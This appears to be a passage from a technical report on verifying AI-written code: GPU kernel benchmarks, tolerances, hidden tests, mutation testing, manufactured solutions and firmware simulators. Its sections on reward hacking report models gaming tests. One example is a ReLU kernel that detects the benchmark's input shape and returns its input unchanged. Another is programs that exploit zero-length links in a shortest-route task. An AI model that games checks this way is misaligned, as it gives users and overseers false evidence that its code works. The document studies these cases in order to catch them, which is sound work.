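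Most of the studies use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems. In each problem, a model is given a PyTorch program and must write a faster version with its own kernels. The programs are 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations, and 50 whole neural networks. KernelBench runs both versions on five random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance. The five inputs all have the same shape, meaning the same size in every dimension, and their values usually lie between 0 and 1.

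### A kernel that skips the last block

A GPU kernel usually cuts its data into blocks of equal size and works on many blocks at once. Suppose an agent writes a kernel that doubles every number in a list, using blocks of 256. For a list of 1,000 numbers, 1,000 ÷ 256 is about 3.9, which integer division rounds down to 3. Three blocks cover 768 numbers, and the kernel never computes the other 232. It should round up instead:

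$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{256} \right\rceil = \left\lfloor \frac{n+255}{256} \right\rfloor.$$

This gives four blocks for $n = 1{,}000$. They cover 1,024 positions, so the kernel also needs a condition to ignore the last 24.

If the list has 1,024 numbers, or any other multiple of 256, rounding down and rounding up give the same result, so the faulty kernel returns the correct answer. A million random lists of 1,024 numbers would not reveal the fault, but one list of 1,000 should. Most of KernelBench's sizes divide evenly into blocks, as *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the code for a partly filled last block seldom runs.

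Even the test with 1,000 numbers can pass by accident. The 232 skipped positions hold whatever was in that memory before, which may be the correct output if the reference program ran first. Filling the output with an impossible value before the kernel runs prevents this.

### What five passing inputs show

For five inputs, the exact form of the $3/n$ bound gives

$$q \le 1-0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45,$$

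so five passes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 45%. A kernel that fails on 40% of random inputs would still pass all five about 8% of the time.

In practice the five inputs do better than that, because each may contain millions of numbers, so a fault that affects one number in a million would often show up. But adding more inputs of the same kind hardly helps. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 published AI-written kernels with five random inputs and then with 32, and the number that failed rose from 177 to 179.

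Different inputs helped much more. Of the 548 kernels that passed on all five inputs, 136 (25%) failed when the researchers tried other values in the same 32-bit number format, such as very large, very small or negative ones. Some of those values may be ones the kernels were not meant to handle, so the 25% is better evidence of how little the five inputs covered than of how many kernels would fail in use.

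Some faults appear only when many input values are related in an unlikely way. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's check and found faults in 600 (8.6%), using a method that analyzes all possible inputs at once. The tool was inconclusive for another 3,047, so the true number of faulty kernels is probably higher.

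One of the 600 programs was supposed to add 64 numbers, but a loop stopped one step early, so it added only 32. The program then applied GELU, a function common in neural networks that returns almost zero for any number below about −3. On KernelBench's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both below −3, so the faulty program and a correct one both returned almost zero. In 400,000 simulated outputs, their results differed by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance.

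### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so a typical share is about 0.0000025. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench allows an absolute difference of 0.01, which is 4,000 times the typical share, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) reports that zeros would pass on 4 of the first 60 problems in 16-bit arithmetic and on 2 in 32-bit.

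Two wrong kernels in their experiments had already passed this way. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.741 times PyTorch's speed, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times PyTorch's speed. They looked into it only because no hardware could move the data that fast.

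Agarwal and his co-authors now measure the error relative to the size of the correct output $y$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat y-y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} < 0.02,$$

where $\hat y$ is the kernel's output and $\lVert y\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of its elements. For a kernel that returns zeros the ratio is exactly 1. For the one that split its rows it is about 383.

This ratio can stay small when a fault affects very few numbers. If a million outputs are of equal size and the kernel returns zero for one of them, the ratio is only 0.001. The researchers therefore also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value. In this example it is 100%, so the kernel fails. Dividing each error by its own correct value can give a misleadingly large result when that value is close to zero. One of their earlier checks did this and made three correct kernels look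 wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$.

A very tight tolerance also distorts the results. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop mainly to the test rejecting correct kernels that add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. The rejected kernels tended to be slow, so the model's average speed on the remaining problems rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's.

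### Honest mistakes and reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing a test or scoring well without doing the intended task. *KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Meta and Stanford, gives an example. GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs for this problem contain no negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether its input measured 4,096 by 393,216, as in the test, and if so returned it unchanged, which made it 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For any other shape, it ran a proper ReLU.

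For another problem, the same model computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = E[X^2]-E[X]^2.$$

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic and needs only one pass through the data, but it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers. For example, the values 10,000 and 10,001 have a variance of 0.25, but both terms in the formula are about 100 million. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the result can only be a multiple of 8. GPT-5.5's kernel had an error below 0.0001 on KernelBench's inputs, but 0.236 on inputs three times as large. This looks like an honest and well-known mistake.

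Zhang and colleagues caught both kernels by running every answer on four sets of inputs that the models had not seen: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative numbers exposed the ReLU shortcut, and the rescaled ones exposed the variance formula. Both kernels were right on the benchmark's usual inputs but wrong on others, so testing on other inputs catches them without anyone having to work out why the model wrote them that way.

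Hacks and mistakes also mix when a system keeps the fastest of several kernels that pass. Code that skips part of the work tends to be faster, so the selection favours it even if the model left out the work by accident. Training on test results adds a further incentive. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a reward of zero for a kernel that fails its tests and, for one that passes at $s$ times the speed of PyTorch's compiler,

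$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}.$$

A correct kernel that only matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, while a wrong one that passes the tests at 283 times the compiler's speed would score almost exactly 1. To counter this, the researchers added automatic code analysis and a second model that looks for hacks.

The distinction between a mistake and a hack matters more once a test has caught one. A mistake calls for a correction, but a hack is a reason to recheck earlier code by the same model that passed the same tests.

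### How much survived better tests

*KernelBench-Verified* also corrected the speed comparison. Recent Nvidia chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which PyTorch uses if the programmer changes one setting. KernelBench had left that setting off, so a kernel could look faster than PyTorch just by using the faster mode. With the setting on and the hidden tests in place, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's, and none of the seven models was faster than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the speed correction. On 35 of the 250 problems, the hidden tests rejected at least one model's kernel that had previously passed.

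After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately checked their code for hacks. Both models accepted 405 kernels and flagged 6, while Claude alone flagged 8 and GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34. The researchers examined the six that both had flagged and judged four to be hacks. The other two had hard-coded a loop length to match the problem's dimensions, which is normal practice.

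Four hacks in 453 is a reassuringly low rate, but it is weaker evidence that the code is correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect simplifications whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. The four hacks are also debatable. One of these kernels averaged a loss over a table of about a billion entries but matched each target value to a row instead of a column. With random inputs, the average hardly changes. The researchers call this a hack, but an accidental indexing error would produce the same code.

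They then removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the instructions for those four problems and asked for new kernels. None of the four hacks came back. Four cases is a small sample, but this fix takes almost no effort.

### Varying shapes without rejecting good code

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, June 2026) tested 24 kernels, 15 of them sound and 9 with a planted fault. Each ran in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic on random cases that included awkward sizes, such as 3 or 1,025. The test compared each kernel's output with a reference computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which kept the reference's own rounding errors negligible, and used a separate tolerance for each operation. It caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 sound ones.

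One of the faults was in softmax, which divides $e^{x_i}$ by the sum of $e^{x_j}$ over the whole row. Suppose a kernel handles four positions at a time and the row has three numbers. The kernel should fill the fourth position with $-\infty$, because $e^{-\infty}=0$ adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel used 0, which adds $e^0=1$. For a row of three zeros, it would return 1/4 for each instead of 1/3. With 256 numbers in the row, no position is left over and the fault disappears. The fault showed up in 6 of 10 cases with awkward sizes and in none of 10 with regular ones.

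The perfect score is limited evidence. Sarkar planted the faults, modelling them on mistakes that language models are known to make, so the result doesn't show how often real models make them. In Li and colleagues' adaptation of an extended version of the collection, even a check with five random inputs caught all ten faulty kernels, so the collection is too easy to show which way of testing is best.

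Harsher inputs can catch more faulty code but also flag more correct code. A companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs. Awkward sizes detected the faulty kernels 78% of the time and raised no false alarms. Extreme values detected them 99% of the time but also flagged correct kernels 94% of the time, because the inputs included infinities and the check flagged any kernel that passed them on.

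Ordinary large numbers can also cause false alarms, because rounding error can make two correct kernels disagree when thousands of large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. Du and colleagues avoid this by trying every new input on a kernel they already trust and discarding the input if that kernel fails. They also found two KernelBench problems on which the 32-bit reference disagrees with its 64-bit version by more than the tolerance, so test results on those problems are weak evidence of whether a kernel is correct.

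Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shape fixed in their tests, because a kernel written for one size can be much faster. In one of their examples, a loop that always runs 64 times lets the compiler prepare all 64 steps in advance. But tests at a fixed, convenient size can't catch a kernel that skips its last block. Whether to vary the shape depends on which sizes the user needs. A kernel that has to handle only one size should reject all others, and a test can confirm that it does.

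Li and colleagues found another 362 kernels that passed the five-input check and failed only in 16-bit formats. Of these, 359 would not run in those formats instead of returning wrong numbers, and their publishers had not clearly promised 16-bit support. A kernel that won't run is inconvenient, but far less dangerous than one that gives a wrong answer.

### Hidden tests and realistic inputs

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 28 models each convert 30 C programs to CUDA. The models saw the original code and one example, but not the evaluation code or its private test cases. One program finds the shortest route between every two points in a network. In an early round, the researchers chose the length of each link at random between 0 and 256, which gave every point about 25 links of length zero. These links connected the whole network, so every shortest route had length zero. Four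 models wrote programs that exploited this and ran at 24 to 78 times the speed the researchers had thought possible. After the researchers switched to measured delays between computers on the internet and reran all the models, no program exceeded that limit.

Another task involved solving equations with a special kind of matrix. Five models used a faster method that works well for such matrices but may fail for others. The researchers called this reward hacking too, although the choice was defensible because the task description had said the matrices would be of that kind. The description was at least partly at fault, since matrices in real use aren't guaranteed to be of that kind. Switching to a general matrix removed the shortcut.

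Hidden tests still missed bugs. In the results from November 2026, a language model read the code of solutions that had passed and reported 77 possible bugs in 67 of them. A separate agent then tried to reproduce each bug by running the unmodified code on permitted inputs. It reproduced 56, failed to reproduce 11, rejected 9 and could not test 1. One program stopped before the end of its data when the size was 2,000 by 1,501, much like the kernel that skipped its last block.

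The researchers inspected every reproduced bug and withdrew the pass from 28 solutions, 14 for wrong outputs and 14 for errors such as crashes. They considered the other bugs borderline, for example because the output was still correct. The 67 solutions were those in which the first model had claimed a bug, so 28 in 67 is not the error rate among all solutions that passed. The result shows that requiring a reproducible failure can filter a model's bug claims before they reach an expert.

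### Planting faults to measure the tests

Ferenczi and colleagues measured the tests in their COBOL migration by planting faults, a method called mutation testing. Du and colleagues used it on a much larger scale for KernelBench, starting from correct kernels for 188 problems. They used simple rules to change a plus to a minus, remove an instruction to wait, or round the number of blocks down instead of up, which produced 10,303 altered kernels.

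Some changes make no difference to what a program does, and counting those as missed would make any test suite look worse than it is. The researchers therefore removed kernels that did not compile or that compiled to identical code, and then looked for at least one valid input that exposed each remaining fault. The score is

$$\frac{\text{faults that the tests detect}}{\text{faults that some valid input exposes}} = \frac{6{,}136}{7{,}384} \approx 83.1\%.$$

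KernelBench's five inputs thus missed 16.9% of the faults, but the share varied greatly by type:

| Type of planted fault | Example | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two dimensions swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Meaning | Ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Number of blocks rounded down | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Instruction to wait removed | 400 | 27.8% |
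| Precision | Sum kept in 16-bit numbers | 271 | 78.6% |

Precision was the weakest point here, as in the COBOL migration. A team that planted only arithmetic faults would think its tests were much better than they are.

Choosing test inputs by the faults they expose improved detection more than the changes in *KernelBench-Verified*, which raised it by 8.5 percentage points (4.0 from the hidden inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance). With only two inputs per problem, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults, but this overstates the method's performance because they chose the inputs using the same faults. When they chose inputs using half the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs per problem detected 94.8%, still well above what KernelBench detects with five.

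A language model can suggest such inputs, and it does better with some expert knowledge. The researchers asked one to write tests for 1,154 faults that KernelBench had missed. When the model was told only that the existing tests might miss subtle bugs, its tests caught 42.9% of the faults. When it was given a list of fault types and safe input ranges, they caught 61.0%, although it also had more attempts. When it was shown examples of the actual faults, they caught 57.3%. A team with one expert may therefore benefit from having that expert spend an afternoon writing a page on how programs in the field usually go wrong.

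A high score still covers only the types of fault that someone thought to plant. It can show that one test suite is better than another, but not that a kernel is correct.

### A checklist

These steps apply to most code that a team can compare with a reference, not only to kernels.

1. Write down which sizes and number formats the code must accept, and test all the formats. For blocks of 256, useful sizes include 1, 255, 256, 257 and 1,000. For a bank's overnight program, the equivalent is the number of records in a file, including none.
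2. Set the tolerance relative to the size of the correct output, and confirm that a program which returns only zeros fails.
3. Take inputs from real use where possible, and add negative, very small and very large values that could plausibly occur. If the correct output is the same for every input, or identical to the input, choose others.
4. Keep the final tests where the agent can't read them, and replace any whose results it has seen.
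5. Confirm that the new code actually ran. Li and colleagues found a program that passed 24 tests because it called only PyTorch and never used its own kernel. When they ran the kernel, its output had the wrong shape.
6. Put a program known to be correct through the whole procedure. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors during their study, and a hand-written correct kernel exposed four of them.
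7. Plant faults of several types in a correct program, including rounding and boundary faults, and run the tests on each version. Every fault that gets through and changes the program's behaviour points to a missing input or a loose tolerance.

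## Checking results when no correct answer is known

A laboratory that simulates a new material for the first time has no trusted program or known output to compare its results with. But someone who understands the physics usually knows a few facts about the answer, which testers can turn into checks. For example, energy may have to stay constant, or a spring may have to stretch twice as far under twice the load. The easiest check needs one run and some arithmetic, while the hardest may need changes to the code and repeated runs on finer and finer grids.

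### Conserved quantities and exact special cases

Suppose an agent writes a program that computes a planet's path around a star. The planet speeds up as it moves towards the star and slows down as it moves away, but its total energy stays the same. The program can print that energy at every time step. The value will vary slightly because the program moves the planet in small steps. If the energy drifts, and shorter steps don't reduce the drift, the program has a fault.

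Checking that a simulated planet's energy stays constant takes almost no effort, but incorrect programs can easily pass. A program that never moved the planet would pass, and so would one whose gravitational constant was 1% too large, as long as it used the same constant to calculate the energy.

An exact solution for a special case would expose the wrong constant. A planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$ takes a time

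$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}}$$

to go round once, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. With $G$ 1% too large, the simulated planet would finish about 0.5% too soon. The formula is in any introductory textbook, so this check doesn't take a specialist.

But special cases are simple, so they leave much of a program untested. Astronomers often measure distance in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, which makes $r = 1$ for the Earth. A program in which gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square would still give the Earth the right orbital period, because $1^3 = 1^2$.

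Fluid-flow software has had the same problem. In one standard test, a fluid fills the gap between two flat plates, one of which slides. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the stationary plate to the moving one. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, points out that this makes the viscosity term zero everywhere, because the term depends on how the speed profile curves. A program with the wrong viscosity could therefore pass the test. According to Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, some early accuracy claims for commercial programs were misleading because they relied on flows as simple as this one.

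Hamdi and colleagues give a recent example from their experiment with separate coding and testing agents. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for the stretching of rubber-like materials, and the first version matched an exact solution to within about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The tester, GPT-6 Astra, could run the program but not read its source, and it found several failures by trying other loads and grids. In one test it shifted the whole edge of the object sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have shifted by that amount too, but one did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative.

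### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's outputs for related inputs must relate to each other. A tester can check it without knowing whether any single output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method, with finding the shortest route through a network as one of its examples. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard in a large network. But if every link is equally long in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a program that gives two different distances is wrong.

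The planet program has to satisfy a similar relation. If the planet starts four times as far from the star, moving in the same direction at half the speed, its path should have the same shape, be four times as large and take eight times as long. A program in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance breaks this relation. A program with the wrong $G$ still satisfies it, because it holds for every value of $G$, so finding that error requires a different check.

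In data analysis, many relations concern changes that should make no difference. Suppose a program joins a table of patients to a table of laboratory results. Shuffling the rows of either table should not change which result belongs to which patient. If the program matches rows by position instead of by patient number, a single shuffle reveals the error, even though the joined table looked normal. If one patient appears twice in the first table and the program counts that patient's results twice, shuffling does not reveal the error, but comparing the number of results before and after the join does.

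Studies with planted faults show how much the choice of relation matters. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) used eight relations to test BBMap, a program that works out where short pieces of DNA belong in a genome. The relations involved changes such as shuffling, duplicating or removing pieces. The weakest, which raised the pieces' quality scores, detected only 3% of the planted faults.

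Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, planted faults in 12 small programs that changed their scientific behaviour, for example by breaking a conservation law. Metamorphic relations that matched the type of fault scored 0.275 on average, where 1 would mean that they detected every fault, and relations that did not match scored 0.061. The difference was smaller than the researchers' preset threshold for a large effect. Even so, the low scores suggest that relying on one or two relations is risky. A team probably gains more from adding a different kind of relation than another of the same kind.

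Metamorphic relations also need a tolerance, because even a correct program can violate one slightly. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of earlier research, reports that metamorphic tests of programs for partial differential equations found faults that tests on special values could not.

### Choosing the answer first

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as temperature or velocity change over space and time. Most of those that simulators solve have no exact solution that anyone can write down. A tester using the method of manufactured solutions instead chooses an answer and then changes the problem to fit it.

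Roache works through an example with Burgers' equation, a simple model of a moving fluid:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \alpha\,u_{xx}.$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at time $t$ and position $x$, $\alpha$ is the viscosity, and the subscripts stand for rates of change. The tester picks a function, such as $U = \sin(t)\,e^x$. It doesn't solve the equation, and substituting it leaves a remainder:

$$Q = U_t + U\,U_x - \alpha\,U_{xx} = \cos(t)\,e^x + \sin^2(t)\,e^{2x} - \alpha \sin(t)\,e^x.$$

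If the tester adds this remainder to the original equation as a source term, giving

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \alpha\,u_{xx} + Q,$$

then $U$ is an exact solution. The tester gives the program $Q$, takes the starting and boundary values from $U$, runs it, and subtracts $\sin(t)\,e^x$ from the output at every grid point. The difference is the program's error.

The chosen function, such as $\sin(t)\,e^x$, doesn't have to describe a real fluid, because the test checks only the mathematics. But it has to exercise every term. In two dimensions, a sum such as $F(x) + G(y)$ would leave a term like $u_{xy}$ untested, because that derivative of the sum is always zero. Roy also advises against letting one term dominate the others and recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials.

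For realistic equations, $Q$ can fill a page, so testers normally have algebra software derive it and write it out as code. They should start from the written equations, not from the program. If an agent leaves the viscosity term out of the program and then derives $Q$ from that code, $Q$ will lack the term too, and the test will pass.

The method also requires a program that accepts arbitrary source terms and boundary values. If the program doesn't, someone has to modify it. Each option that changes the equations also needs a new $Q$. An agent can do much of this work. A reviewer can then run the modified program with $Q = 0$ on ordinary problems and check that it gives the same results as the original.

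One early use of the method was to check about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that a computer algebra system had generated. Roache, who helped develop the method, writes in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (1998) that checking this code by reading would have been impossible, but that the test verified it convincingly. He considers reading source code "neither necessary nor sufficient for verification", which is encouraging for a team with a new simulator and nobody able to review it line by line.

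### How fast the error shrinks

A single error is hard to interpret. If the largest difference from the manufactured solution is 0.040, the program may have a fault or the grid may simply be too coarse. A finer grid separates these explanations. For a correct program and a smooth solution, the error on a fine enough grid with spacing $h$ is roughly

$$E(h) \approx C h^p,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Halving the spacing divides the error by $2^p$, so two runs are enough to measure $p$:

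$$p = \frac{\log\big(E(h)/E(h/2)\big)}{\log 2}.$$

Textbooks give the order that each numerical method should reach. If a method should be second order and the error falls from 0.040 to 0.010, then $p = \log 4/\log 2 = 2$, as expected. If it falls only to 0.020, then $p = 1$, and the program probably has a fault. These invented results for a second-order method show how three programs with the same error on the first grid can differ:

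| Grid spacing | Correct program | Program with a crude formula at one boundary | Program with a wrong term in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| $h/2$ | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| $h/4$ | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| $p$ from the last two rows | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Checking the error against a tolerance on the first grid could not distinguish these programs, whatever tolerance was chosen. With the crude boundary formula, the error still shrinks to zero as the grid is refined, but too slowly. The program with the wrong term converges to the solution of a different equation, so its error levels off.

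The test can detect very small faults. Roache describes a commercial groundwater program in which a less accurate formula in a single corner cell reduced the measured order of the whole solution to 1. Roy ranks four ways of judging a program, from least to most rigorous: an expert's opinion of the output, the size of the error, whether the error shrinks, and whether it shrinks at the expected rate, which is what this test checks.

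A low $p$ doesn't always mean a fault. The grid may still be too coarse for the formula to apply, or the solution may contain a jump, such as a shock wave. Many programs solve their equations by repeated approximation, and stopping too early distorts the result. Roy recommends keeping the error from stopping early, and rounding error, at least 100 times smaller than the error under test.

*PDE-SHARP* (2025) reports that most of the model-written programs it tested were first order, but some may have been correct implementations of first-order methods. A team should therefore have the agent state its method and the expected order before anyone runs the test.

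Without a manufactured solution, a tester can still estimate $p$ from results on three grids:

$$p = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{f_h-f_{h/2}}{f_{h/2}-f_{h/4}}\right)}{\log 2},$$

where $f_h$ is the program's result at spacing $h$. This is cheaper but much weaker. In the table's last column, the result changes by 0.012 and then by 0.003, which gives $p = 2$. The program with the wrong term passes, because it converges to the wrong answer at the right speed.

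### A blind test

The best evidence on how many mistakes this approach catches comes from a blind test in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000). Knupp put mistakes into a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari tested each version with manufactured solutions. One of the 21 versions contained no mistake. Salari detected all ten mistakes that would have affected the program's accuracy. Several others went undetected, as expected, because the method cannot reveal mistakes that leave the answer unchanged, such as one that only makes the program slower.

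All ten mistakes were detected, but with so small a sample, the Wilson interval for the underlying detection rate runs from 72% to 100%. One person chose the mistakes, and agents may make different ones. Some faults also add an error that shrinks at exactly the expected rate, so measuring the order of accuracy would miss them. Still, the result is far better than those for metamorphic relations, probably because a manufactured solution gives the correct value at every grid point, while a relation only constrains how two outputs differ.

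### Solving the right equations

Engineers distinguish verification, which Roache describes as "solving the equations right", from validation, "solving the right equations". A program that treats air as incompressible can solve its equations correctly, pass every check in this section, and still be useless for simulating a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. To find that out, someone has to compare the results with measurements or know when the assumption fails.

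Roache advises finishing verification before comparing the program's results with experiment. Otherwise a coding mistake can happen to offset a flaw in the model, and the match with experiment will seem to confirm equations that the program never solved.

Agents can also misread a request and choose the wrong equations. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, an established open-source program. Users write an input file listing the equations' terms and the boundary conditions, and MOOSE does the numerical work. Between 41% and 60% of the models' files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 68%. On a subset that the researchers solved, 56 of 63 such files gave results that differed from the expert's by more than 1%. Verifying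 MOOSE could not have prevented these errors because they were in the input files.

The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, so their error rates are probably higher than an agent's would be in ordinary use. Song and colleagues' method for detecting the errors is more widely useful. Because each entry in a MOOSE file adds a known term, a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. Their program accepted all 962 harmless rewrites of correct files. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 harmful changes and marked the other 27 as undecided.

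This approach needs a correct statement of the intended equations. When models wrote that statement themselves, some misread the request and then changed correct files to match their mistake. When an expert wrote it, the comparison helped all four models tested to repair their files, and it helped more than asking them to check their own work. Experts make mistakes too, and one revision of the benchmark corrected 38 terms in 34 of its 220 reference problems. The method also suits MOOSE unusually well, whereas in an old Fortran simulator, one term of an equation may be spread over several routines, and no simple program could extract it.

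### Can a model propose the checks?

Language models readily suggest metamorphic relations, but some are invalid. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), ChatGPT proposed relations for several programs, and both human experts and a GPT model scored them. The experts gave lower scores for correctness, and judged one relation that shifted the data for a regression program to be only partly correct. The GPT model was consistently positive, so asking a model to grade its own relations is a poor way to screen out invalid ones.

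A relation of this kind may hold only under certain conditions, which are easy to miss. For example, adding 10 to every $x$ value leaves the slope of a fitted line unchanged if the line can cross the vertical axis anywhere, but usually changes it if the program forces the line through the origin. A tester who doesn't know which kind of line the program fits may reject correct code.

Newer models can write good tests when someone tells them what to test. Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 models the name and description of each test and asked them to write the code. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Success rates ranged from 34.7% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs themselves but had a success rate of only 49.9% on the tests, so a team's best coding model may not be its best tester.

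Agents that had to choose their own tests often chose ones that were too general. Of the 249 wrong programs submitted in the same study, 70.3% had passed checks of general properties that the agent treated as proof of correctness. For example, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that an object moved as a whole without deforming, but its program failed on a distorted grid. The study did not examine how agents had checked their correct programs, so the percentage doesn't show that such checks are useless.

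### How far textbooks can replace the specialist

Textbooks are most useful where theory guarantees the relations that correct results must satisfy. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation, the search for the best plan within given limits, as one of the few fields where this is true. For example, relaxing a limit can never make the best achievable plan worse. In most other fields, according to the paper, testers guess relations, extract them from data or collect them from many people, and can't be sure they are valid.

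Textbooks also cover most of what a team needs to check that a program solves its equations correctly. They give the conserved quantities, many exact solutions and the expected order of accuracy of common numerical methods. Software can do much of the remaining work. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that derives manufactured solutions and their source terms, then runs the tests on successively finer grids. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), researchers used such tests to audit a collection of solvers before training a model on them, and measured an order of accuracy of 2.00 for one method of simulating flow through porous rock. An engineer with good general training in numerical methods can judge a result like that without being a specialist in the physics.

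General books help less with choices specific to a project. Textbooks can use different sign conventions and all be correct, as long as nobody mixes them. *LQCDMaster* (2026) presents an agent that writes programs for the theory of quarks and the force that binds them. Static checks, test runs and automated criticism found its routine mistakes but missed two mismatches in sign or phase conventions, which the researchers found only by comparing the results with those of expert-written programs. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and made the same mistake in both its program and the expected results of its tests.

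*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of AI-assisted simulation, notes that recognising wrong physics takes expertise that a newcomer lacks. If a laboratory can get only a few hours from a specialist, those hours should go into writing down the equations, the sign conventions, the units, the meaning of each parameter and the conditions under which the equations hold. An agent and a competent numerical engineer can build most of the checks from that document. If nobody can write it, the laboratory can still show that the program solves some set of equations accurately, but it will need measurements to determine whether those equations are the right ones.

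## Running the code in a simulator before the real machine

Most of the checks so far require running the new code. This may not be possible if the machine is scarce, the manufacturer hasn't finished it, or a mistake could damage something. A simulator is a program that imitates the machine. An agent can run code in it thousands of times without risk, and a tester can inspect values that are hard to reach inside a real chip.

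A simulator shows what the code does, but a tester still needs a way to judge whether that is right. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write firmware, the software that controls a device, for small boards with sensors and buttons. One program should have switched a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but it set the wrong bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always 0. An agent that could only read the program's printed output accepted the 0 because there is normally almost no ultraviolet light indoors. When the agent could also control the simulated light, it set the ultraviolet level to 1,500, still saw 0, and found the fault.

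### What each level of simulation leaves out

A functional emulator carries out the processor's instructions and gives the same results as the real processor, so it shows whether firmware that should turn on a fan at 30 °C does so at 30 °C or at 31 °C. It usually ignores how long each instruction takes, which can hide serious faults. For example, kernels for Ascend chips have to wait for data to finish copying before adding it. An emulator that finishes every copy before starting the next instruction would give the right sum even if the agent had left out the wait.

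A timing-accurate model also counts clock cycles, so it can show whether the fan comes on soon enough. The model runs more slowly and often covers only the processor and its memory, leaving out heat, power use and delays elsewhere in the device.

Circuit simulation calculates the voltages in the wiring. If a button connects a pin to ground when pressed, the processor reads a press as 0, and firmware that expects 1 will do the opposite of what the user wants. An emulator can't reveal this error unless it includes the wiring, so EmbedGym combines emulators with a circuit simulator and models of 41 components. EmbedGym still simulates the circuit in the diagram, which may differ from the soldered one. Chip designers simulate circuits too, but they mostly calculate digital signals at each clock tick from code in Verilog or VHDL. These simulations normally don't check whether a signal can cross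 the finished chip before the next tick.

With hardware in the loop, the code runs on the real chip while test equipment supplies its inputs and records its responses. This method leaves out the least of the real machine, but it tests only the board on the bench, in situations that someone thinks to create. It can also be slow. Many teams try out circuits on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring they can reconfigure after manufacture. In *FPGAgent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed three to five hours to prepare each design for an FPGA.

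### Changing the inputs

Zhao and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from controlling the simulated hardware. Eight models attempted 598 firmware tasks with three levels of access. When the models had only a compiler, their firmware compiled in 99.7% of attempts, but 19.9% of the firmware that compiled failed hidden tests in the simulator.

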